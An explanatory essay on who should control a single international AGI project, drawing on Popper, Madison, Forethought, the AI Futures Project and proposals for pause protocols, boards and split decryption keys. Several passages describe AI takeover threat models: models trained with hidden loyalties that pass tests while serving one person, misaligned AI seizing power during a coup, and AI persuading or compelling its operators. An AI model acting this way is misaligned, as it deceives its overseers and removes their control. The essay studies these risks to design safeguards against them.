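One reader of Forethought's note argued on the forum LessWrong that even aligned AGI leads to an AI takeover, because the people who control it could soon choose to become as intelligent as the AI and would then no longer be human in the usual sense. In his view, people would remain in charge only if the AGI gave governments the means to prevent any other AGI and then deleted itself. Even so, someone would first have to decide to build such an AGI and give up everything else it could do.

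### Decisions that a treaty cannot make

A treaty can cap compute, but other decisions depend on evidence that does not exist yet, and a treaty cannot make experts agree. In the Plan A scenario, companies resume training in January 2030 because governments have become confident in their defences against the theft of model weights. Larsen writes that the date could slip, but that the plan relies somewhat on people eventually agreeing about whether such theft is possible. The AI Futures Project also wants to limit how persuasive AI systems may be, and Larsen admits the group has not worked out exactly how to distinguish helping someone to learn from convincing them that you are right. Officials would probably have to draw that line case by case.

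Rules written now might also be the wrong ones. Engineers who build things that must not fail often start from a detailed specification. *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, by a physicist who worked for six years at a firm that built missile guidance systems, calls it a mistake for people worried about AI catastrophe to work towards such specifications for AGI. A specification is most useful when its writers know how the machine can fail, and nobody yet knows in enough detail how AGI could fail.

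A treaty cannot remove the discretion of the people in charge, but it can narrow it a good deal by settling who decides and what happens when they disagree. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) draws on interviews with experts to describe seven measures for reducing the risks of a project under one government's direct control. It takes no position on whether to centralise. Members of an international project might agree, for instance, to stop training at a certain level of capability unless most of them vote to continue, so that a careless director could not go ahead alone. But somebody would still have to measure the capability and judge the evidence, and a director who controlled the tests could influence both.

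Many people can share discretion over decisions, as members of a parliament do, but in an AI project secrecy and speed would limit it to a few. *AI 2040* predicts that if a company wins the race and aligns its AI, a tiny group or even one person will control the world's only superintelligences for some months, and that some of the options these systems offer will amount to taking over the world. It also guesses that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand this and carry on anyway, perhaps because they consider themselves the lesser evil.

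Naam (2026), in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, prefers a world with many competing AI systems. He describes the alternative as one superintelligence built by "the most trustworthy people, who also happened to get there first". The most trustworthy people are unlikely to get there first, because a race rewards speed, not honesty. Governments that founded an international project could choose its leaders on grounds other than speed, though few of the proposals would require them to.

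### How the AI Futures Project rates a single project

Larsen, one of the group behind Plan A, lists a "CERN for AI" among four potentially competitive alternatives to the plan. In his version, regulation would keep all other projects substantially behind the single project. The other three alternatives are an indefinite halt, strict domestic regulation before any international deal, and agreements to limit the number of AI chips. His verdict is tentative because nobody has publicly worked through any of these alternatives in as much detail as Plan A. He warns that plans without a detailed scenario are more likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions.

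In *Comparing Possible Plans*, Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's six authors, estimates how well Plan A and its main rivals would turn out. Hamamoto gives his figures for five options. The last column below divides the chance of a great future by the chance of avoiding a takeover, assuming that a great future requires avoiding one.

| Plan | Misaligned AI does not take over | Great future | Great future if AI does not take over |
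|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 72% | 42% | 58% |
| B: sabotage of China's programme | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| C+: slowdown through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 56% |
| C: leading company slows down by itself | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% | 40% |

None of the five is a CERN for AI. Plan B comes closest, because it merges the staff, compute and algorithms of the major American companies into one project that the president ultimately controls. Other countries ask how they can check what the project is doing and get no satisfactory answer. But Plan B's estimate also reflects sabotage and the danger of war, so it is poor evidence about a project that several governments supervise.

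The last column is more relevant to the question of who is in charge. Even under Plan A, Lifland gives a 30 per cent chance that AI stays under control but the future is still not great. Power concentration is surely one of the many ways that could happen. The proportion of great futures is lowest in the race, where the group thinks a chief executive or a president would find the opportunity to become a dictator too tempting.

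The authors also disagree about the technology, which counts against the strong claim. Under Plan C, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a misaligned takeover at roughly 70 per cent, while their co-author Ryan Greenblatt puts it at about 20. Since they are judging the same plan, they probably differ mostly over how hard alignment is. The gap between them is about 50 percentage points, whereas Lifland estimates that Plan A is only 32 points better than Plan C at preventing a takeover. If people who have thought about alignment this much differ so widely, its difficulty could easily matter more than who is working on it.

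### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, drew up a longer list of what an AGI project would need. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) covers command, motives, secrecy, security, attitude to alignment and resources. Yudkowsky wrote it in November 2017, but MIRI did not publish it until 30 May 2022, when it released the draft with light editing because its staff had repeatedly failed to produce a revised version they liked. MIRI had already summarised the list publicly in 2017, when it wrote that it did not believe any existing project had all the qualities on it.

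*Trustworthy command* concerns the people who give the project its orders. In an international project, they would include ministers as well as the director, since a dishonest government might be able to replace an honest director.

*Commitment to the common good* concerns what the people in charge want. MIRI hoped that humanity would have a long, stable period to work out what future it wanted. MIRI expected anyone who rushed to impose an idea of the best possible future to make catastrophic mistakes, even with good intentions. Good leaders would therefore use their AI to end the immediate danger and then leave most of the large questions to everyone else, which would take a lot of restraint from people who had just gained so much power.

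*Research closure* means that the project keeps its discoveries about building AI to itself, and *strong operational security* means that outsiders cannot steal them. Both protect the project's lead, but they also mean that fewer people can tell when its leaders are wrong, so a closed project needs better leaders than an open one. One reader added that closure and security would not stop researchers from quitting and taking what they had learned to a competitor. A worldwide ban would help prevent this, but only while governments enforced it.

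In MIRI's summary, *alignment mindset* means having a security mindset and giving alignment work heavy priority. People with a security mindset assume that a system has flaws they have not found, and they do not trust it until they can explain why it is safe. MIRI wanted developers to state and check every basic assumption behind their belief that a system was aligned, and to reject any change that stopped them from understanding the system, even if it made the system more capable.

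*Requisite resource levels* are what the project needs to stay ahead, including enough of a lead to spend substantial time on safety. Governments could supply these more easily than the other five qualities because they can pay for compute and forbid rivals to catch up, but they cannot create a security mindset by law.

MIRI thought that even a project with these qualities would succeed only if its developers understood in detail how their system worked inside. They would therefore have to choose designs that were easy to understand from the beginning. MIRI expected most other designs to take years to align afterwards. Today's companies train large neural networks whose inner workings they understand only in part. Even ideal leaders who took over this technology might need years to make it safe, and they would succeed only if others gave them that time.

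In the replies, a reader asked whether to be encouraged that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares were no longer concentrating on their own alignment research. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered "Discouraged," because both men felt that their past efforts had failed. He also said that MIRI was most held back by a shortage of people with promising new ideas about alignment and of competent executives who could understand such an idea and run a large project largely on their own. MIRI had been thinking about good leadership for years and still could not find enough such executives. A government that knew less about the subject would probably find the search harder, although it could offer more money and prestige.

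MIRI wanted the first AGI to do only a limited set of tasks, because it thought such an AI would be easier to make safe than one that worked out what humanity wanted and acted on it. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought the reverse might be true. She argued that an instruction to avoid undesirable side effects contains many hidden complications, whereas an agent's goals might have a fairly short mathematical description. Yudkowsky replied that it would be far harder to train an AI to pursue what people really want than to train it to accept correction. The director of an AGI project might have to choose between these positions, and it is hard to appoint someone competent to do so when the experts disagree about which choice is right.

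### Competence and trustworthiness together

Yudkowsky's list includes several kinds of skill and several kinds of honesty, and a project might have one without the other. The table gives the typical result of each combination.

| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Competent** | The project waits when evidence of safety is weak, then shares the benefits. The main remaining danger is a technical problem that nobody can solve. | The AI works as intended, and the people in charge use it to gain lasting control. The typical result is power concentration. |
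| **Incompetent** | Well-meaning people trust a weak test and deploy a misaligned system, or fail to protect the weights. The typical result is loss of control or misuse by thieves. | The people in charge cut tests short for private advantage. Loss of control is likely, perhaps during an attempt to seize power. |

Training and better advice could correct the failings of leaders who are well-meaning and incompetent, but not of leaders who are untrustworthy. The table applies to the people whose decisions take effect, who may not be the members of the council.

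Forethought suggests that designs for an AI project differ less in how well they avoid misalignment than in how likely they are to become autocracies. If that is right, governments choosing a design should worry about trustworthiness first. The case for MAGIC rests on the opposite view, that a project's design greatly affects misalignment. Both views could be partly right, because a worldwide ban might greatly reduce the danger from misaligned AI by giving researchers time, while the choice between two voting rules for the same laboratory would mostly affect who held power. Forethought also accepts that a government project might handle misalignment less competently than companies would.

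### The strong claim and the weak claim

The premises support the weak claim well. The head of a monopoly would have fewer informed critics than the head of one company among several, and could make decisions that are harder to reverse. But safety in a competitive field depends on many leaders behaving well, and one reckless company might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the premises don't show that a monopoly is more dangerous overall.

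Other plans would also need good people. An essay from Algorism argues that the weakest part of Plan A is people's conduct, not the technology. Larsen wants a regulator that judges evidence well and resists capture by the industry, which would also require competent and trustworthy people, though they would have less power to abuse.

The strong claim needs a further assumption about the technology. If alignment were easy, even mediocre leaders would avoid a loss of control, although dishonest ones could still seize power. If it were impossible for now, skill at building AI would not help, and good leaders could succeed only by refusing to build it. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an anonymous participant asked Yudkowsky whether his pessimism came mainly from technical or social difficulties, and he said technical. Even with much better cooperation, he expected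 everyone to die, because a handful of projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI three months or two years later.

That reason would be much weaker if governments enforced a ban, because the project could then wait. But the project's leaders could not maintain the ban alone, so the outcome would also depend on inspectors, chipmakers and foreign governments.

The strong claim comes closest to being true if alignment is difficult but possible, progress is very fast, and nobody outside the project can intervene in time. A director might then make the decisive choices between council meetings. If progress took six years instead of one, the members would have time to replace a bad director, and their voting rules would matter much more.

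## The argument against relying on the people in charge

If the director of a single project could make the decisive choices between council meetings, many political thinkers would advise the governments behind it not to rely on finding an exceptionally good director. Their argument, which is much older than AI, is that a plan that becomes a disaster under bad leaders is a bad plan even if its first leaders are excellent, because nobody can guarantee that the leaders will be good.

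### Popper's question

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper blamed Plato for making "Who should rule?" the central question of politics. The answer is almost bound to be the best people or the wisest. Popper thought this answer useless, because even people who give it admit that rulers often fall short. He wanted to ask instead how to organise institutions so that "bad or incompetent rulers can be prevented from doing too much damage". He suspected that rulers have rarely been above average, morally or intellectually, but his argument assumes only that some of them will be bad.

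For Popper, the most important question about a government is whether people can get rid of it without bloodshed. He wrote in *On the Theory of Democracy*, a 1987 essay for Der Spiegel, that if they can, it does not matter who rules, and the government has a strong incentive to keep them content. MAGIC does badly by this test because it has no body that could dismiss its leaders. Under MacAskill's plan, a simple majority chooses the project's head and could presumably dismiss him. Washington could therefore remove a bad director, but the eight allies could not remove one Washington liked.

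Dismissal works less well against incompetence. Voters can put up with a bad economic policy for four years, learn from it and choose another party, but a project that lost control of a superintelligence might get no second attempt. The threat of dismissal might make a director more careful, but it could not repair the damage. Popper's question of how to limit the harm bad rulers can do therefore applies to AI better than his preferred answer, which is to make them removable.

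Popper thought that institutions need good people. Institutions are like fortresses, he wrote, which "must be well designed and manned". He also denied that rulers can usually do as they please. Even the most powerful tyrant needs secret police and hangmen, and has to make concessions to keep them. Popper wrote in 1945 that this would remain true as long as one man could not gather enough physical power to dominate everyone else, and he evidently thought it safe to assume that no one could.

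### Madison's rival ambitions

Popper wrote little about how to design institutions that restrain rulers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* links his question to an earlier and more detailed answer by James Madison, who helped to write the American constitution and defended it in essays. Madison wrote in *Federalist, no. 51* (1788), "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." Since men also run the government, he argued, its designers must first enable it to control the people and then make it control itself. He considered elections the main check, but thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions".

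His chief precaution was to divide power among offices whose holders would have both the legal means and a selfish motive to resist each other. For this to work, the holders of one office should have as little say as possible in appointing the holders of another, and should not control their pay. Judges who depended on the legislature for their salaries, for example, would be independent in name only. An AI project could easily break both conditions. If the director appointed the safety panel and set its budget, the panel's members would need unusual courage to order a halt to a training run.

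Madison also considered giving power to a ruler who is independent of society and can protect the weak from the strong. He called this a "precarious security" because such a ruler could as easily side with the oppressors or turn against everyone. A single project that depended on a wise and impartial director would have the same weakness.

Madison's scheme works only if each rival has some means of resisting the others. A legislature can refuse money to a president, and a president can veto its laws. If one office in an AI project controlled a superintelligence and the other offices had only votes, they might be unable to check that office, however ambitious they were.

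### Selecting the people in charge

Governments would have to choose a director from the people willing to serve, who may be less trustworthy than qualified people in general. The job could offer more power than any other in the world, which would attract people who want power. Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty qualified people would abuse the post, and that half of them would apply, compared with a tenth of the others. Then about one in five applicants would abuse it if appointed. Nobody can measure the true share for a job that does not exist, but it could be much lower, because people who fear an AI catastrophe also have a strong reason to apply.

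Another problem, Popper argued, is that people in authority tend to choose subordinates who believe and obey over those who doubt and resist. He said they mistake a quick grasp of what they want for initiative, and he thought this helped explain why armies struggle to pick good commanders. The director of an AI project should accept being overruled by the council, but should refuse if a minister privately asks them to get rid of a safety test. Governments could easily select for obedience, but might not want a director who would refuse such a request.

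Popper concluded that nobody is likely to devise an institution that reliably picks outstanding leaders. This is plausible, but governments can still rule out many unsuitable candidates by checking their backgrounds and looking for financial conflicts of interest.

### Power and pressure

Someone who is a good choice to hold power may not remain one. Popper pointed out that Plato, who wanted philosophers to rule, had at least nine tyrants among his former pupils and associates. Callippus, a member of Plato's Academy, became a trusted comrade of Plato's friend Dio, who made himself tyrant of Syracuse. Callippus murdered Dio and took his place, but lost power after thirteen months. Clearchus, another pupil, posed as a democratic leader before making himself tyrant of Heraclea. Popper cited Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and took Plato's record as a sign that few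 people can hold such power without being corrupted by it.

The Greek examples leave it unclear whether a leader's character changed or he was a bad choice from the start. Clearchus may have wanted to be a tyrant all along. The difference matters to a government hiring a director, because better screening would help against hidden ambition but not against a later change of character. Nobody has yet held the kind of power that the head of a successful AGI project would have, so a candidate who sincerely promised to resist its temptations might be wrong.

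Pressure can have the same effect on people who don't want power. A director who had promised to stop after a worrying test might hear that a hostile government was six months behind, and that thousands of people would die in a war if it caught up. The director would feel that pressure most strongly when a pause was most valuable. Forethought, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), warns that if governments centralised development to beat China, it could become politically harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a longer lead.

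### Succession

Leaders also die, retire and lose elections. MacAskill's interim treaty could last until 2045, and the United States is due to hold five more presidential elections by then. If five different people won them, each with a 90 per cent chance of being trustworthy, the chance that all five were trustworthy would be about 59 per cent. The other founding governments, the director and the chief engineers would change too.

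A good leader can make this problem worse, because people are most willing to give wide powers to someone they trust, and the next leader inherits those powers. Popper thought that relying on a wise leader to choose a wise successor would leave too much to chance, since a single accident could undo the plan. The alternative, a formal procedure for choosing successors, brings back all the difficulties of selecting a leader.

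Succession also complicates the case for going slowly. A slower project would give its members more time to dismiss a bad director, but it would also have to last through more changes of government. Each extra year is another chance for the wrong person to take charge, so going slowly is safest if the project can remove people easily.

### Judging trustworthiness in advance

A selection committee cannot see how candidates behave when nobody is watching, and anyone who planned to misuse the project would have every reason to behave well until they controlled it. Suppose that 80 per cent of candidates are trustworthy and have clean records, and that four-fifths of the rest have been careful enough to keep clean records too. A clean record then raises the chance that a candidate is trustworthy from 80 per cent to only about 83. The committee should still look for bad records, which would be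 much more informative, but not finding one is weak evidence that a candidate is trustworthy.

Competence is easier to assess. A committee could ask candidates to predict the results of safety tests, or examine what they did when an earlier project went wrong. But nobody has had much chance to demonstrate the skills needed to handle systems more capable than people.

Assessing the director would be harder for a country without a seat on the council than for member governments, because it could not interview the director or read the security files. It would have to trust foreign governments' judgement of a person it had not chosen, who might soon have the power to disarm it.

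### Power concentration in a single project

Forethought's note on a single western project explains why these failings would do more damage there than in one company among several. The project would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and fewer outsiders would have the technical knowledge and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would also lose a commercial reason to behave well. Companies that compete for customers may have to show that their AI serves the user's interests and not secretly their own, but a monopoly's customers can't switch to a competitor.

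The rest of the world would probably also get worse AI. Competing companies want to sell their best products quickly and cheaply, which spreads the technology. A single project could keep its strongest models and offer the public much weaker ones. The researchers stress that this gap would affect much more than the quality of chatbots, because future systems may greatly increase what their users can do in the world. A population with access only to old models would be less able to resist a project that used new ones.

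Their third reason is that a single project would be closer to the American government. The president has limited attention, and a single project would get more of it than each of five would. As the project and the government grew closer, neither would be well placed to check the other.

Governments could try to prevent the danger by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and by forbidding the project to buy advertising, invest in the media or lobby politicians. Forethought doubts that these measures would be as reliable as competition. A company that stops selling good products loses money to its rivals, but a monopoly that sells them only because of a rule can stop when the rule changes. The researchers had seen no plan that convincingly explained why an extremely powerful project would keep obeying its own checks and balances.

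They conclude tentatively that centralising western development would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, though they call the whole question very unclear. Their conclusion depends heavily on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misalignment is below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who thought misalignment much more likely might accept a greater risk of tyranny if a single project really would reduce the danger from misalignment.

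An international project would be less closely tied to Washington than a western one if several governments truly shared control. But if it also had a worldwide monopoly, as MAGIC would, no other developer could expose it or compete with it, whereas a western project would still face Chinese developers.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

Popper's tyrant needed helpers, and many coups have failed because their leaders had too few. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev and failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. Tom Davidson discusses the report in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), starting with how people stage coups without AI.

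The most direct route is to replace the people a ruler needs. A head of government could give the work of soldiers, police officers and civil servants to AI systems that obeyed him personally. He would not have to win over the army if machines did the fighting, and no official could leak an illegal order or refuse to carry it out. This could happen gradually and for respectable reasons, since the machines might be cheaper and better at the work. Replacing these people would require AI that could do most of their jobs, including the physical ones.

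Someone other than the ruler could also use *hidden loyalties*. A developer could train a model to behave well in every test while secretly serving one person. If the armed forces then adopted the model, it could turn against the government whenever that person chose. A model that helped design its successors might pass the loyalty on to them, so a few engineers could corrupt many later systems by tampering with one. The danger is worse in a monopoly because, as Forethought points out, fewer independent experts would be able to find the tampering. Every government that relied on the project's models would also be exposed to the same hidden flaw.

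*Exclusive access* is dangerous even if nobody tampers with the AI. People who controlled the best AI could use it to plan strategy, design weapons, carry out cyberattacks and persuade others, while everyone else had weaker systems or none. They would have the equivalent of a huge staff of brilliant advisers who never resigned in protest. A single project with a ban on frontier work elsewhere creates exclusive access on purpose, to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. But if the project's leaders turned out to be dangerous, the public would have no comparable AI.

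The three routes would suit different people. The director of an international project would have no army to automate, so he would be more likely to use hidden loyalties or exclusive access. A president or prime minister could order that the project's AI replace the army's staff. Under MacAskill's voting rule, the American president would have the best opportunity, since he would have both a large army and a majority on ordinary decisions. He might not want to use it, but the argument is that if he did, it might for the first time not matter much whether anyone else agreed.

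A coup of this kind might also end with the AI in charge. One reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* on LessWrong argued that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and could not easily use other people to keep it under control. A misaligned system could then very easily take power for itself. The reader added that if the AI did hand power to the plotters, that would at least suggest that alignment was working. If so, an attempt to concentrate power could also cause a loss of control, and a society could not treat the two risks as alternatives to choose between.

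### The case against secret development

Honest leaders can also fail because too few people check their work. Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind Plan A, argued this in his 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expected that a company that built AGI would keep it secret for months, for fear of a public outcry and its competitors, while using it to speed up its own research. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the AI was safe. A similarly small group of executives and selected officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously.

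Having few reviewers is dangerous because a misaligned system may look safe to most of the people who examine it. If each reviewer had an independent 2 per cent chance of noticing a serious flaw, 30 reviewers would have about a 45 per cent chance of finding it between them, and 300 would have more than a 99 per cent chance. Real reviewers are not independent, and colleagues who trained the system together are likely to share blind spots. They also have careers and friendships that depend on whether the system is judged safe. But insiders can run experiments on the model, so one good insider might be worth many outsiders who can only read about it.

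Kokotajlo's argument was about companies, but it applies at least as strongly to a secret international project. MAGIC would divide its scientists into compartments, so even most of its staff could not judge the whole system. An outside scientist who suspected a flaw would not know enough to describe it, and might go to prison for trying to learn more. The objection applies less to Brundage's version, because he wants the project to be open about its methods and results while guarding the weights.

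Plan A's answer is for companies to publish nearly all their research. Cotra subtitled her defence of the idea "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". One reader of *AI 2040 Plan A*, the scenario's announcement on the Alignment Forum, objected that total research transparency is to some extent the opposite of protecting AI from hackers. Since there are plausible arguments for both, he preferred plans that people can amend later, and publication is hard to undo. This is a good objection to publishing everything at once but a weaker defence of secrecy, because a small secret group's decisions about deploying superintelligence may be just as hard to undo. A project could begin by giving several hundred outside experts access and widen it later. That would meet much of Kokotajlo's concern without telling the whole world how to build the system.

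### Whether several projects would avoid the problem

Supporters of a single project can reply that several projects may concentrate power too. Forethought's researchers accept that an intelligence explosion might let the leading company dominate everyone else, but they do not think this is inevitable and suggest safeguards such as outside oversight of the leader. They also do not think that the rising cost of training must leave only one developer. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could split the revenue equally and both make a profit.

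Having several projects also gives more people the opportunity to attempt a coup. Suppose the head of a single project has a 5 per cent chance of attempting one, and each of five competing company heads has the same chance. The five companies would produce five times as many attempts on average, so they would be safer only if having rivals with similar AI made each attempt more than 80 per cent less likely to succeed. That might well happen, since the other four would have the means and a strong motive to resist, which is the kind of check Madison wanted. It would not happen if one company had a long lead, or if all five worked for the same ambitious president.

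The reply therefore shows that competition alone is not enough, but not that a monopoly is equally safe. Forethought expects the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement to matter more than the choice between one project and several, and notes that a good version of either depends heavily on the American government doing its job well. People who reject a single project because they distrust officials may still need the same officials to regulate the companies.

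### Whether a coalition is harder to capture

MacAskill defends an allied project on the grounds that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than one democracy. Besides the point about the median leader, Forethought's note on his plan argues that each member would worry that the others might use the project to dominate it, so each would insist on checks before joining. This is a better argument than an appeal to the leaders' good character, because it works even if they are selfish. Madison made a similar claim for a federal system, in which different governments control each other while each also controls itself. A would-be dictator in one member country would have to overcome his own courts and voters as well as his allies.

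How well this works depends on the allies' real powers, which are slight wherever a simple majority is enough to make a decision. A coalition also offers little defence against hidden loyalties, since engineers could put them into a model without anyone's vote. The members' fear of each other does not protect countries outside the coalition, because nine governments that prevent any one of them from dominating the others might still agree to dominate non-members.

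Coalitions can also make it unclear who is responsible. Popper, in his essay for Der Spiegel, preferred two-party politics because voters can tell whom to blame, whereas each party in a coalition can blame its partners. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that he overlooked how often American voters face a divided government, which makes blame just as hard to assign. The problem is real even if Popper's remedy is doubtful. If a nine-member council approved a reckless deployment, each minister could tell his parliament that the others had insisted. Publishing the votes would help, but a secret project might not do so.

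Even so, this reply is stronger than the others. A project whose important decisions required several independent governments to agree would be much harder for one person to seize openly than a national project.

### Whether a good leader could give power back

The last reply is that concentrated power need not be permanent. A good leader could use the project to get through the dangerous period and then hand over control. George Washington, for example, gave up command of his army in 1783 when he might have kept it. Forethought's note on AGI and world government proposes that the first project run under an explicitly temporary agreement, with lasting arrangements to follow. MacAskill would also avoid locking in major decisions where possible. This would let people correct early mistakes and give countries outside the coalition some hope of a fairer settlement.

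But the critics say nobody can count on having a leader who would give power back. A bad leader would ignore the date, or declare an emergency and extend it. An honest one might do the same, because the technology would still be dangerous and he would trust himself with it more than he trusted his likely successors. He would also have to decide who should receive the power, and if AI had meanwhile taken over most of the work of government, there might be no institution left that could use it.

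A fixed date for the end of the leader's authority still has some value, because soldiers, engineers and member governments all know when to stop obeying. That can be enough to remove a leader who depends on them. It would do very little against a leader whose AI had already replaced them, so the date would have to come while the project still needed them.

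## Safeguards meant to work whoever is in charge

A fixed end to the leader's authority is one of several safeguards that governments could build into a project before they know who will run it. People who design such safeguards accept that a single project would give its leaders dangerous discretion, but they think good design could remove enough of that discretion that governments would not need to find an exceptional director. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, argue that putting the right people in charge "won't be enough", because power corrupts and because advanced AI might learn to persuade or compel its operators to do things they normally wouldn't. Because of this second risk, which Popper and Madison did not have to consider, even a director of excellent character might need protection from the project's own AI.

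Safeguards that work well against a leader's honest mistakes may do little against bad faith. An incompetent leader who means well will usually cooperate with them, but a dishonest one will look for ways around them.

### Seven safety features

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance for *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, but she does not say how many. She leaves power concentration aside, so most of her proposals would help honest leaders avoid mistakes. In an international project, a treaty would have to do what she asks of Congress.

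She says there are four priorities but describes only three. The project should keep assessing how hard alignment is, for instance by checking whether its remedies for deceptive behaviour still work on larger models. It should keep the option of giving up the race if the evidence is bad. It should also plan from the start for what happens after AGI, including how to use a decisive advantage without violence and without ending other countries' sovereignty. She thinks this last aim may be impossible, in which case she would turn to diplomacy.

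Hastings-Woodhouse's seven features are information escalation, pause protocols, board oversight, audit and risk monitoring, a geopolitics division, a verification project and a plan for automated research. *Information escalation* means that technical staff would report to the leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased a model's compute by a set factor, and whenever a model showed one of a list of capabilities. For emergencies, she would copy CRITIC, the system that American agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president. Such warnings used to take about nine and a half hours to arrive, and within a year of its introduction CRITIC had brought that below one hour.

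The *pause protocols* would let even junior technical staff stop a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop production. Staff would do this through a designated colleague who had no contact with the model, so the model could not have manipulated that person. Staff might have an hour to justify the halt, and more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. This limit makes it harder for a saboteur to delay the project with false alarms.

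The project would also pause at fixed checkpoints: before a training run, after its first main stage, before staff used the model internally, and before the model got access to new systems or data. At each one, the technical teams would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. The checkpoint before internal use would cover a step that the voting rule in Intelsat for AGI may not. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, and concludes that long pauses are likely.

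The *board* would consist mainly of civilian technical experts with legal power to forbid training or internal use. In 1945, four physicists advised the American committee on the use of the atomic bomb, but nobody had to follow their advice. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes choosing members roughly as the United States chooses its Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president names up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. An international project could instead limit how many members come from any one country. Finding qualified people might be harder than agreeing on that limit, since a survey of 111 AI experts found that most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

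Two separate teams would support the board. Internal auditors would check that staff followed the rules and look for weaknesses in the rules. The *risk monitoring* team's only job would be to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people who wanted to continue would not also produce the estimate used to decide whether they could.

The *geopolitics division* would track rival projects. It too would be separate from the builders, because they might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Several scientists on the Manhattan Project later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. The division would also plan for crises, such as a theft of model weights, a threat of war, or an attempt by insiders to seize power. That last plan might require an emergency shutdown or military force, and someone other than the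 project's leaders would have to be able to carry it out.

The *verification project* would develop ways to check compliance with a future treaty. This would make a pause more attractive because rivals could prove that they had paused too. Finally, the *plan for automated research* would limit AI systems' authority and how much they could speed up the work. If AI systems made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

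Together these features would make it much harder for a well-meaning director to miss a warning. Their protection against a dishonest director depends almost entirely on the board's independence, because a director who influenced appointments to the board could use it to make reckless decisions look respectable.

### The chain of command

Jeremie and Edouard Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists for their report for the company Gladstone AI, and they want an American project that stays ahead of China. They say no national security professional they spoke to takes cooperation with Beijing seriously. But their chapter on the chain of command covers how to stop one person or a small group from using a superintelligence on their own, a problem any project would have.

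Harris and Harris's main model is the control of nuclear weapons, which also has to combine speed, secrecy and democratic accountability. In some circumstances, officers such as base commanders can launch them without waiting for the president, subject to extra checks. Harris and Harris would similarly let a few people make narrowly defined urgent decisions, but require several independent approvals for major ones. They leave open how many approvals would be needed and which decisions count as major. Someone would also have to test people in the chain of command for signs of blackmail or foreign influence, and there would have to be a way to remove them that a compromised official could not control.

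The nuclear comparison is weakest on the instructions a user can give. An officer with a nuclear weapon can choose little more than where to aim and whether to fire, so codes and keys can cover every choice. But a person with access to a superintelligence could ask it for almost anything in ordinary language. Harris and Harris want these requests checked before the AI receives them, but do not know how this would be done. They would also stop anyone from working alone with a highly persuasive model.

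Their most practical proposal is that overseers talk to the researchers directly and constantly. Dozens of people in government and the AI companies complained to them that some companies use their policy teams to filter what officials hear. Direct contact would also mean that a council didn't have to rely on its director for information. A legal duty to report problems would help too, because an engineer who reported one could say the law left him no choice.

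Harris and Harris insist that these checks must be in place before anyone needs them, because a small group that already controlled the technology could block them. They admit that checks take time and that secrecy keeps the controlling group small. A project in a close race would probably give up the checks first.

### Keys and kill switches held by several countries

A government that controls the data centre can ignore a chain of command. MacAskill's plan therefore adds physical limits to the voting rule. In the Forethought version, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each of the nine founders part of the decryption key. At least six founders, or two-thirds, would have to cooperate to decrypt the weights.

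Encryption scrambles the weights using a secret number called a key, so the founders need to divide only the key. Forethought suggests doing this with Shamir's Secret Sharing. In its simplest form, the method lets two people recover a number, such as 7, together but not alone. Someone picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each person one point on it, say (1, 10) and (2, 13). Together they can draw the line and read off the 7. One point alone reveals nothing, because a line can be drawn from it to any number on the axis. To require six people, the project would use a curve of the form *y* = *s* + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*₅*x*⁵, where *s* is the key. Any six points determine this curve, but five do not. Each founder would hold one point, or share.

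How much protection this gives depends on how likely founders are to be *captured*, meaning that someone who would misuse the project controls their share. If each of the nine has a 20 per cent chance of being captured, independently of the others, the chance that at least *k* are captured is the sum of C(9, *j*) × 0.2ʲ × 0.8⁹⁻ʲ for every *j* from *k* to 9, where C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* founders. The chance that at least six are captured, which is enough to use the weights, is about 0.3 per cent. But four captured founders could block any use of the weights, because only five others would remain, and the chance that at least four are captured is about 9 per cent.

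| Shares needed to use the weights | Chance that captured founders can use them | Founders needed to block use | Chance that captured founders can block use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 5 | 2% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 4 | 9% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 3 | 26% |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 1 | 87% |

A higher threshold makes misuse less likely and obstruction more likely. Obstruction is usually safer, since a model that nobody can run does no harm. But a captured founder might demand concessions in exchange for its cooperation, or stop the project from using its AI to defend against a stolen copy.

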